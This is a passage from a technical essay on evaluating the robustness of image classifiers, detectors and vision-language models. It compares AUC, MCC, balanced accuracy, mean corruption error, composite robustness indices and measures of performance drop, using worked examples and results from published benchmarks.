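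Yang and colleagues explain this with Bayes' theorem. A detector's score estimates the log-odds that an image is fake, given the images it was trained on, and zero is the best threshold only if new images follow the same distribution. If the new fakes differ from the old ones in a consistent way, the error in the log-odds is roughly constant, and adding one number to every score corrects it. They estimate that number from a small sample of the new images, with or without labels, without changing the network. The correction cannot change AUC, so any accuracy it recovers had been lost to a misplaced threshold. In their model, however, only the fakes shift, which brings the two classes closer together and would lower AUC.

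Choosing a new threshold for each test can also hide a uniform shift in the scores. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), which also deals with generated images, reports accuracy at the threshold that best separates the two classes in the evaluation data. That threshold moves with the scores, so this accuracy, like AUC, does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount.

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three networks that look for missing people in drone photographs, under simulated smoke, rain, darkness and six other conditions. They set each network's threshold once, by maximising F1 on clean validation data, and kept it for every condition. They argue that a rescue team has to commit to a threshold before a mission, so tuning it to each condition would measure a best case that the team can't achieve.

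A fixed threshold can exaggerate a failure, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In the darkest condition, recall fell to zero for all three networks on both data sets, and the area under the curve showed the same collapse. Unlike in the seven-item example, then, lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem. They also report that only 2 of 759 people were found in 300 real night photographs. An operator would get no warning, because the network's output is the same when it misses everyone in a frame as when the frame is empty.

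Specificity and MCC are not available for this task, since nobody can count the patches of ground where a network rightly sees no one.

### When AUC does move

AUC changes when a perturbation affects the scores of positives and negatives differently, but it doesn't show which class's scores moved. Yang and colleagues found that detectors missed fakes. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) put real and generated images through one to five processing steps, such as blurring, recompression and watermarking, and found that the losses came largely from false alarms on real photographs. Both failures can lower AUC, but missed fakes call for a lower threshold and false alarms for a higher one. *REALIS* uses AUC as its main measure but also reports false-positive and false-negative rates.

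AUC can even rise for reasons unrelated to the network. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector's AUC increased when the test images were compressed as JPEGs. The real images were already JPEGs and the fakes were PNGs, so compression changed the two classes by different amounts. Re-encoding all the images in the same format reduced the increase from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining increase came from images made by BigGAN, an old generator whose low-resolution output interacts unusually with compression.

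Pooling several perturbations in a single AUC adds another complication, because it compares positives under one perturbation with negatives under another. If the seven items above are pooled with copies whose scores are 3.5 lower, the positive has the higher score in 41 of 48 pairs. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.85, compared with 0.92 for the originals or the copies alone. Pooling is useful here because it reveals a shift that doesn't affect the separate AUCs, but the result depends on the mixture of perturbations.

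*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) used 15 types of image corruption to compare scores meant to predict when an image classifier would be wrong. It points out that a score that does best on each type does not necessarily do best on every mixture of them.

### A change in the share of positives

Suppose the network treats each kind of item exactly as before, with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, but positives become rarer or more common. If *π* is the share of positives,

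precision = *π* · recall / (*π* · recall + (1 − *π*)(1 − specificity)).

When *π* falls, there are fewer positives to find and more negatives that can cause false alarms, so precision drops, and F1 drops with it. Lift is precision divided by *π*, so it cannot exceed 1/*π*, and this limit rises as positives become rarer.

| Measure | 1% positive | 10% positive | 50% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
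| Lift | 13.9 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| MCC | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.949 | 0.935 | 0.875 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

AUC does not depend on how common each class is, as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), a study of event detection from seismic and industrial sensors, uses AUC partly because the share of events differed between its data sources.

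*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* describes AUC as sensitive to class imbalance. The probability that defines AUC does not depend on how common positives are, but an estimate of it from only a few positives is unreliable. The paper's claim can therefore hold if it is about such estimates.

Making perturbed copies of the clean items keeps the share of positives fixed, which avoids the problem. If the clean and perturbed sets are separate, a difference in that share can reverse the result. Suppose 1% of the clean set and 50% of the perturbed set are positive, with recall and specificity as in the 1,000-item example. Recall falls from 0.80 to 0.30 and balanced accuracy from 0.875 to 0.647, yet F1 rises from 0.24 to 0.46, MCC from 0.32 to 0.41 and kappa from 0.22 to 0.29.

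### MCC, balanced accuracy, kappa or AUC?

Chicco and Jurman want MCC to replace AUC as the standard measure for two-class problems. They argue mainly that a high MCC always comes with high recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value, whereas a high AUC does not guarantee high precision or negative predictive value. They trained classifiers on three sets of medical records. On the first, of patients with hepatitis C, AUC looked respectable at 0.781, but precision was close to zero and MCC was only 0.135. An earlier paper by Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, made a similar case against balanced accuracy.

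Chicco and Jurman's comparison of MCC with AUC is partly uneven because they calculate MCC at a threshold of 0.5 and AUC over all thresholds. A low MCC with a high AUC may therefore only mean that 0.5 was a bad threshold for that classifier. This difference is useful in a robustness test because it distinguishes a loss of ranking ability from a misplaced threshold.

They also object that AUC counts a corner of the ROC plot where recall and specificity are both below 0.5. That corner lies wholly under any curve that stays above the diagonal, so it adds the same 0.25 to every such classifier's AUC. This 0.25 cancels out when the tester subtracts the perturbed AUC from the clean one.

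Critics of MCC object that it depends on the share of positives, which Chicco and Jurman acknowledge and give a formula for. In *BenchMetrics*, Canbek, Taskaya Temizel and Sagiroglu report that Straube and Krell recommend balanced accuracy over accuracy, F1 and MCC for this reason, based on a single hypothetical classifier. They also cite Delgado and Tibau, who showed pitfalls in kappa on unbalanced data.

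Canbek and colleagues compared 13 measures by calculating each one for every possible confusion matrix of a given size (286 for ten items) and scoring the measures on 18 criteria, including how smoothly each one changes and how much it depends on class imbalance. MCC ranked first and balanced accuracy second. They call a measure "robust" if it behaves well mathematically, which does not show whether it detects a loss of robustness in a network. The comparison also includes many matrices that no trained network would produce.

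The choice between MCC and balanced accuracy on perturbed data depends on whether the clean and perturbed sets have the same share of positives. If the share differs, MCC can rise while the network gets worse, as shown above. If the share is fixed and positives are rare, balanced accuracy can barely change despite serious damage. For example, if 1% of items are positive, recall stays at 0.80, and a perturbation raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, balanced accuracy falls only from 0.895 to 0.875, while precision falls from 0.45 to 0.14 and MCC from 0.59 to 0.32. MCC is therefore the better warning for a network that will work at one site with a known share of positives, but balanced accuracy or AUC is safer for comparing sites.

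Kappa depends on the share of positives in the same way as MCC, and its chance level also changes with the number of alarms the network raises. It is more useful for measuring how much two sets of answers agree when neither is treated as correct.

The 2025 ISO/IEC draft requires measures that suit the task, without favouring any particular one, and refers testers to a separate specification on classification. That specification (ISO/IEC, 2022) covers most of the measures above and adds others, such as a weighted average over classes.

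### A cancer detector at new hospitals

*Finding Holes*, a study of prostate cancer, shows how much a judgement of robustness can depend on the measure used. Its network is designed to detect cribriform cancer, a growth pattern in which the tumour has many small holes. The study tested the network first on an internal validation set and then on samples from three external sources. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

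| Measure | Internal data | External data |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | 0.92 (0.85–0.98) | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) |
| Specificity | 0.93 (0.89–0.96) | 0.70 (0.63–0.76) |
| AUC | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 (0.72–0.89) | 0.55 (0.45–0.64) |

The network is robust in recall but not in specificity. It finds about nine in ten cribriform cancers in both settings, but the share of other cancers it wrongly flags rises from 7% to 30%. The fall in AUC is moderate, and a reader could not tell from it alone that nearly all the damage is in false alarms. It does show that the network also became worse at telling the two kinds of cancer apart, because raising every score by the same amount would have increased recall and left AUC unchanged.

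Which of these results matters depends on what happens after the network flags a sample. 30% false alarms mean extra work for a pathologist who checks each flagged sample, but they could harm patients if the flag decides the treatment.

*Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues that the measure should match the problem and that no single measure suits every problem. It shows that MCC, error rate and F-measure each lead to a different best boundary between the classes on the same simulated data.

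The comparison is simple when the tester can assign a weight to each kind of error. In the 1,000-item example, suppose a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of *k*. The weighted total is 20*k* + 45 on clean data and 70*k* + 5 on perturbed data, so the perturbation does harm whenever *k* is above 0.8. For a tumour detector, where a miss may be a hundred times as serious as a false alarm, the total rises from 2,045 to 7,005. For a spam filter, where deleting a genuine message may be ten times worse than letting an advertisement through, *k* is 0.1 and the total falls from 47 to 12.

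## How are results over many kinds and strengths of disturbance combined into one score?

An accuracy–severity curve plots a network's accuracy at several severities of one perturbation. The following invented figures are the accuracies, in per cent, of two networks classifying increasingly noisy images.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 70 |
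| Network Q | 85 | 84 | 83 | 78 | 20 | 70 |

The averages are equal, but P declines steadily while Q does better up to level 4 and then collapses. Q is the better choice if the noise never exceeds level 4, but it is dangerous at higher levels. The average also depends on which levels the tester includes. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of image representations, leaves out the highest of five standard levels because the damage often hides the object. Leaving out the highest level here would raise P's average to 72.5% and Q's to 82.5%.

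Averaging over severity levels loses more information about some perturbations than others, because degradation rises much more steeply for some. *CrowdCC* (2026) tests networks that estimate how many people are in a photograph, using 23 perturbations at three levels. For far-field defocus, the mean degradation relative to clean performance rose from 17.71% at the lightest level to 181.89% at the highest. For several other perturbations, it barely differed between levels. Mean degradation rose with severity for all 23 perturbations, though it may not for individual networks or photographs.

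### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The usual way to combine such curves comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 perturbations, which they call corruptions, at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three of the corruptions add noise, four blur the image, four imitate weather or daylight, and four are digital effects such as pixelation. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 altered versions of the validation set.

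Let *E*(*s*, *c*) be the tested network's error rate under corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *R*(*s*, *c*) the error rate of a reference network. The corruption error is

CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *R*(*s*, *c*),

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the reference. They divide by its errors because some corruptions are harder than others; fog, for instance, often hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Papers usually give mCE as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100.

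The relative version first subtracts each network's clean error:

Relative CE(*c*) = Σₛ (*E*(*s*, *c*) − *E*_clean) / Σₛ (*R*(*s*, *c*) − *R*_clean).

The relative mean corruption error (relative mCE) is the average of the relative corruption error over the corruptions. A network whose error does not rise under any corruption has a relative mCE of zero, however many mistakes it makes on clean images.

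The mCE and relative mCE led to different conclusions about progress. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, and its mCE of 76.7 was clearly better than AlexNet's. By relative mCE, however, Hendrycks and Dietterich found no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets, and if anything a slight decline. The newer networks made fewer errors under corruption because they made fewer errors on clean images.

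### How the reference affects the ranking

In this invented example with two corruptions, networks X and Y have the same average error but different mCEs.

| Network | Error under corruption 1 | Error under corruption 2 | Average error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 40% | 60% | 1.00 |
| X | 40% | 36% | 38% | 0.70 |
| Y | 56% | 20% | 38% | 0.60 |

For X, the corruption errors are 40/80 = 0.5 and 36/40 = 0.9, which average 0.70. For Y, they are 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.60. X's error is 16 points lower under the first corruption, and Y's is 16 points lower under the second. Y gets the better score because dividing by the reference's error gives each percentage point under the second corruption twice the weight. In general, mCE is a weighted average of errors, with the most weight on the corruptions where the reference's error is lowest.

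The choice of baseline can change how mCE ranks models. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, and any baseline with errors to divide by does produce a score. With a baseline that is always wrong, mCE is the plain average error, and X and Y tie at 0.38. With a baseline that errs on 40% of inputs under the first corruption and 80% under the second, X scores 0.725 and Y scores 0.825, so X ranks first.

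Even scores that use the same reference may not be comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and specifies which set of AlexNet error rates it divides by. It also reports the plain average error next to mCE, so readers can see how much the weighting affects the score.

Subtracting the clean error can reverse the result again. Suppose the clean error is 30% for the original reference, 30% for X and 10% for Y. The reference's error rises by 50 percentage points under the first corruption and 10 under the second. X's error rises by 10 and 6 points, for a relative mCE of 0.40, and Y's by 46 and 10, for 0.96. X now looks far more robust, although the two have the same average error under corruption and Y makes a third as many errors on clean data.

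The relative version can also be unstable. If the second corruption raised the reference's error only from 30% to 31%, each additional percentage point of error under that corruption would add 0.5 to a tested network's relative mCE.

### Which corruptions, and how strong?

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. But apart from the division by the reference model's error, mCE gives all 15 types the same weight, so frost on the lens counts as much as JPEG compression regardless of how common each is. Snow, frost and fog make up a fifth of the score even for a camera in a heated warehouse, where they never occur.

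One remedy is to choose corruptions for each application. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, introduce DeepBench, which has a language model choose from a list of available corruptions based on a description of the application. They ran GPT-4o ten times for each of six domains and kept the corruptions it picked in a majority of runs. It chose brightness, contrast and rotation for nearly every domain, but other choices were more specific, such as clouds for satellite images and grid distortion for manufacturing. The choices were stable across runs, but this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the team had set the model's randomness to zero. They also checked the choices against short lists of obviously suitable and obviously implausible corruptions.

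DeepBench calculates mCE and relative corruption error against a baseline model, and measures how often the predicted label changes. Among three models that match images to text, CLIP was the most robust overall, while SigLIP did better in some specialised domains. However, the tasks are less specialised than the corruptions. In the medical test, the models only had to identify the type of scan, such as a chest X-ray or a breast ultrasound. In the manufacturing test, they had to name the object, although the images come from a data set made for finding defects. The results therefore provide little evidence about robustness in diagnosis or quality control.

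Level 3 blur and level 3 noise may differ in strength, because the programmer who wrote each corruption set its levels separately. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, show that even two programs for "Gaussian blur" use scales that do not match. They propose measuring the strength of each level by comparing the altered images with the originals, using the standard measures PSNR (pixel values), SSIM (structure) and LPIPS (differences as a trained network represents them). By these measures, the steps between levels in ImageNet-C-style corruptions are uneven, and for some corruptions the strength does not rise consistently. Becker and colleagues keep the original levels and report the measured strength next to them, but do not claim that it predicts how hard an image is for a network.

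Another approach is to set the levels by what people can still read. For *CHAOS*, a benchmark of questions about charts, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 42 people charts with ten kinds of visual damage, starting at the strongest of ten levels and reducing it until each person could read the chart. "Easy" is the highest level at which at least 90% of participants had answered correctly, "middle" is the level at which the most participants succeeded, and "hard" is the highest level at which anyone did. This gives the levels a shared meaning across kinds of damage. The hard level is the least reliable of the three, since it can depend on one sharp-eyed or lucky participant, and adding participants could only raise it.

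### Training that resembles the test

A low mCE is supposed to show that a network copes with corruptions it has not seen, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ones in the benchmark. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that excluding those exact corruptions is not enough. Many developers use data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. In one experiment, training on geometric alterations reduced errors under motion blur, even though none of the alterations was motion blur. Training on colour changes did not help. The likely reason is that several shifted copies of a photograph, laid over one another, look much like blur.

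To test this more widely, Mintun and colleagues took nine basic alterations and used each of the 512 possible subsets as an augmentation scheme. They described each alteration by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network, then measured the distance from each test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 alterations sampled from a scheme. Error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The nearest sample matters more than the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. When the training set mixed images containing impulse noise with images containing motion blur, error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it.

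Mintun and colleagues then built a second test set, ImageNet-C̄, from corruptions that are far from the original 15, as measured by the same kind of distance. Augmentation schemes designed for robustness did much worse on this set than on the original, although some still did better than ordinary training.

The second set remains useful. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that favours the internal features that change least under corruption. The table gives some of the paper's results, with mCE as a percentage.

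| Network or training method | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50 with the new method | 74.5% | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix (an augmentation method) | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| AugMix with the new method | 74.9% | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 |

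Adding the new method to AugMix lowers mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raises it slightly on ImageNet-C̄. Modern training, which includes stronger augmentation, lowers ResNet-50's mCE by more than 10 points on both sets, so the gain from modern training does not depend on the original 15 corruptions.

ConvNeXt-base, a network from 2022, has the lowest mCE in the table, and the new method lowers it from 53.6 to 50.7 on ImageNet-C. These are standard research networks, not the most capable image models of 2026, but their scores show that the benchmark is far from solved. As with ResNet-50 in 2019, error under corruption has fallen less than clean error. ConvNeXt-base's clean error of 16.0% is about 37% of AlexNet's, while its mCE is 53.6 before the new method is applied. Researchers disagree about whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to natural ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness*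 (2020) argues that they do for real blurry photographs.

### Why two scores can rank the same models differently

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is a larger successor to ImageNet-C that tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Of its 49 perturbations, 42 have three severity settings and the other seven, such as flipping the image, have only one, which makes 133 settings in total. The main comparison covers nine open-weight models on 869 questions sampled from MMBench, which depends heavily on the image, and 532 sampled from MMMU-Pro, which depends more on reasoning.

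Some of these models can answer many questions without seeing the image, so a small drop in accuracy may only mean that they were not using it. Saxena and colleagues therefore measure visual gain, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy with the image removed. They divide the drop in each setting by this gain to get relative corruption error (RCE), which differs from the relative CE of ImageNet-C. An RCE of 100% means that the model does no better with the perturbed image than with no image. They average RCE over all 133 settings to get mRCE. They also calculate mCE, using the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference.

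These are the results for five of the nine models on MMMU-Pro, with ranks among all nine in brackets.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Visual gain (points) | mRCE | mCE | Worst-case drop (points) | Severe-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5% | 7.1 | −6.8% (1) | 98.9 (6) | 7.4 | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7% | 17.0 | 12.1% (7) | 89.0 (2) | 14.5 | 12.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.0% | 14.2 | 16.5% (8) | 89.1 (3) | 12.3 | 16.5% |
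| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0% | 15.1 | 5.2% (5) | 85.0 (1) | 9.6 | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.0% | 10.8 | 24.2% (9) | 101.1 (9) | 9.9 | 27.1% |

Qwen3-VL-4B comes first by mRCE and sixth by mCE. It gets 68.5% of the questions wrong even with clean images, so its mCE could hardly be good under any perturbations. Its mRCE is negative because its accuracy was on average about half a point higher on perturbed images, or two to three questions out of 532. Dividing by a visual gain of only 7.1 points turns that difference into −6.8%. A few unlucky answers on the clean images could produce such a result, and averaging over 133 settings would not remove the error, because every drop is measured from the same clean score.

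Saxena and colleagues give the same basic explanation, that mCE compares absolute error rates while RCE compares each model with its own use of the image. They add that the InternVL models do better by RCE than by mCE, but this seems inconsistent with their figures, which rank InternVL3.5-8B third by mCE on MMMU-Pro and eighth by mRCE. On MMBench the two rankings mostly agree, and Qwen3-VL-30B is first in both.

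Both scores are averages, so they can hide a few very bad settings. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B has an mRCE of 4.4% and a visual gain of 48.4 points, which gives an average drop of about 2 points. Yet in its worst setting it loses 33.9 points, the largest loss of any model. A developer whose software happens to resize images in a harmful way would have that loss on every image. The benchmark therefore also includes the worst-case drop, which is the largest drop in any of the 133 settings, and the severe-failure rate, which is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Molmo2-8B has a severe-failure rate of 4.5%, or six settings. The worst-case drop covers only a fixed list of settings, unlike adversarial accuracy, which depends on a search for the most damaging change to each image.

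The benchmark also shows that a severity label can be a poor guide to how much a disturbance harms a network's performance. Glass blur at low severity lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 8.1 points on average, while reducing brightness at high severity lowered them by only 1.6. Glass blur sometimes did more harm at low severity than at higher ones. Averaging over severities would hide this, and so would testing only the highest level, which would also have missed Informer's worst forecasts.

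Some of the on-or-off perturbations can change the right answer, just as turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. Turning the image upside down lowered the MMBench score by 10.3 points, inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1, and mirroring it lowered it by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues treat all of these drops as failures, but some may come from questions about left and right or about colour, which the model answered correctly for the altered image.

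### Can a composite score be interpreted?

An mCE of 70 means that, averaged over the corruption types, the network makes 70% as many errors as the reference. Some newer benchmarks combine several quantities in formulas that are harder to interpret. A simple test of such a formula is to calculate the score for a network that loses no performance under disturbance and for one that fails completely.

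CHAOS, the chart benchmark, combines clean accuracy *A* with perturbed accuracy *Aₓ* at each level *x*:

robustness = average over levels of [ 1 − (1 − *Aₓ*) / ((*Aₓ*/*A*)² + 1/*A*) ].

Moured and colleagues wanted a score that reflects both the drop in accuracy and the clean accuracy it starts from, so that falling from 80% to 70% counts as more robust than falling from 60% to 50%. They state that the score is 1 when accuracy does not change and 0 when it falls to zero at every level of disturbance, but their formula gives those values only for a model with perfect clean accuracy.

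| Clean accuracy | Score if accuracy does not change | Score if accuracy falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

If accuracy falls to zero, the formula reduces to 1 − *A*, so a model with lower clean accuracy gets a higher score. A model that starts at 10% and then fails completely gets 0.90, almost the same as one that stays at 80% throughout. The formula behaves more sensibly for the models in the benchmark, whose clean accuracies are far above 10%, but their scores still combine accuracy with accuracy loss, and readers need the clean and disturbed accuracies to tell the two apart. Under visual damage, Qwen2.5-VL scores 81.84 out of 100 and GPT-4o scores 79.50. At the hard level, Qwen2.5-VL loses 38 points of accuracy and GPT-4o only 27, but Qwen2.5-VL is still more accurate, at 49.9% against 45.5%.

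*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) combines four quantities into a Robustness Corruption Index (RCI), meant for questions about scientific images, such as chemical structures, under blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation. The RCI averages the relative loss of accuracy, the change in calibration error (how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy), the fall in the variety of the model's answers, and a weighted rate of answers that go from right to wrong. A lower score is better. For models that do not report their confidence, the RCI leaves out calibration error and averages the other three.

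RCI scores are difficult to interpret. On a set of chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 0% right on clean images, yet its RCI of 0.298 was better than GPT-4.1's 0.312. GPT-4.1 got 21.74% right on clean images and 20.79% on perturbed ones. Claude's relative loss of accuracy is undefined because calculating it involves dividing by zero. On a set of mathematical questions, LLaVA-NeXT scored 32.41% both with and without perturbation, yet its RCI was 0.203. That score must come from the components other than accuracy, but the total doesn't show which one is responsible or whether it matters to a user.

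A second index in the same benchmark, T-RCI, scores a model as more and more of the image is cropped from one side. One of its five equally weighted components is the fraction removed. In one example, the index rose from 0.00 to 0.15 while the model kept giving the right answer, which Rehman and Shafique interpret as an early sign of failure. But removing 60% of the image adds 0.12 to the index at that step for any model, so most of the rise may only reflect the cropping.

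Rehman and Shafique defend equal weights by arguing that no theory favours any others. They also tried several alternatives, such as giving accuracy more weight, and the resulting scores correlated at about 0.95 to 0.99 with the originals. This answers the worry that the weights were arbitrary. It does not show that the components are sound, since a sum can be stable under reweighting and still give a better score to a model that got every clean question wrong.

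## Does a smaller drop in performance mean a more robust network?

The 2025 ISO/IEC draft gives a rule for comparing performance on a normal data set with performance on a changed one: "The lower the drop, the more robust the AI system is". The rule is reasonable for comparing networks with about the same clean accuracy. It is unreliable when clean accuracies differ, because which network has the larger drop can depend on how the drop is expressed.

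### Five ways to express a drop

Suppose that on a two-class task, network A's accuracy falls from 90% on clean data to 80% on changed data, and network B's falls from 60% to 52%. Let *a* be accuracy on clean data, *a′* accuracy on changed data and *c* the accuracy of guessing, here 50%.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Favours | A would tie with B at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | *a* − *a′* | 10 points | 8 points | B | 82% |
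| Relative drop, or performance drop rate | (*a* − *a′*) / *a* | 0.11 | 0.13 | A | 78% |
| Retained share of accuracy | *a′* / *a* | 0.89 | 0.87 | A | 78% |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − *a′*) / (1 − *a*) | 2.0 | 1.2 | B | 88% |
| Retained margin over chance | (*a′* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*) | 0.75 | 0.20 | A | 58% |

The relative drop and the retained share always add up to 1, so they always rank networks the same way. The last column gives the accuracy A would need on changed data to count as exactly as robust as B. It ranges from 58% to 88% because the measures differ widely in how they define equal damage.

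The margin over chance matters most when guessing is often right. B started only 10 points above a coin toss and has lost 8 of them. On a task with 1,000 classes, where guessing gets 0.1% right, this measure is almost identical to the retained share. Saxena and colleagues' relative corruption error uses the same logic but replaces *c* with a model's accuracy without the image.

The ratio of error rates describes what users notice: A's users see twice as many mistakes as before, and B's users see a fifth more. But a small clean error inflates it, as it does in regression: a network that falls from 99.9% to 99.7% has a ratio of 3, worse than either A or B. (The mean corruption error also divides error rates, but by those of a reference network.)

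A is still the better network to install because it performs better in both conditions. A buyer who expects the changed conditions can compare A's 80% with B's 52%. Yet a limit of nine points on the absolute drop would rule out A and accept B. The drop is useful for other purposes, such as estimating how much a change of conditions lowers performance or finding out whether a training method makes networks more robust.

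### How clean accuracy affects the drop

The disagreement also occurs with real figures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period and had paid workers confirm what each one showed. The resulting set of 10,000 images is now known as ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

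The table gives four of their ImageNet results, with the last three columns calculated from the accuracies.

| Network | Original set | New set | Absolute drop | Retained share | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 0.83 | 1.48 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.87 | 1.63 |

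All three measures mostly follow clean accuracy. As it rises, the absolute drop shrinks and the retained share grows, which makes the newer networks look more robust, but the ratio of error rates also grows, which makes them look less robust.

Recht and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 results with a straight line, in per cent:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7.

Along this line, an ordinary network's drop shrinks from about 11 points to about 7 when its accuracy on the original set rises from 90% to 95%. Any change that raised accuracy to 95% would have this effect, so a researcher who got this result with a new training method might mistakenly credit the method with making the network robust. Clean accuracy is a confounder here because it influences the drop and also differs between the networks being compared.

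A straight line in percentage points can't hold everywhere, since this one predicts a negative accuracy for any network below 43%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They also offer a simple model of why a line appears. Give each image a difficulty *d* and each network a skill *s*, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(*s* − *d*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the network's accuracy on that set is

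*a* = Φ( (*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1) ).

The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, undoes Φ and leaves (*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1), which rises in a straight line with skill. This is true of both test sets, so the two transformed accuracies also lie on a straight line when plotted against each other:

Φ⁻¹(*a′*) = *u* · Φ⁻¹(*a*) + *v*.

The slope *u* depends on how widely the difficulties spread in each set, and *v* on how much harder the new set is on average. Suppose both sets have the same spread, so *u* = 1, and the new set is harder, with *v* = −0.5. Four networks would then score as follows.

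| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on harder set | Absolute drop | Retained share | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0% | 11.0 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 40.3% | 19.7 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 78.3% | 11.7 | 0.87 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 | 0.98 | 3.4 |

These networks differ only in skill, and the new set is harder for all of them by the same amount. Yet the absolute drop in accuracy is largest for networks in the middle of the range, the share of accuracy retained favours accurate networks, and the ratio of error rates favours inaccurate ones. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation of their results, but it shows that none of these measures is neutral between weak and strong networks.

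### The retained share in *Robust Onion*

Dividing by clean accuracy puts all networks on the same scale, but it doesn't make the retained share independent of clean accuracy, as the table above shows. Researchers still use the share as if it were independent. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) studied open-vocabulary object detectors, which find whatever objects a user names in words. They call the retained share "relative robustness" and describe it as independent of absolute performance, so that readers can compare models and data sets. In the same paragraph, they report that the share of accuracy a detector keeps rises roughly linearly with its accuracy.

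The main exceptions to the linear relationship are detectors that had further training on a specific data set, and some of their robustness scores are misleading. FIBER-B has a mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, of 49.5 on clean images and 30.8 on pixelated ones, so it keeps 62% of its performance. A version with further training on RefCOCO, a data set of descriptive phrases, falls from 15.5 to 10.9 and keeps 70%. The RefCOCO version therefore counts as more robust, although its score on clean images is only half of FIBER-B's score on pixelated ones.

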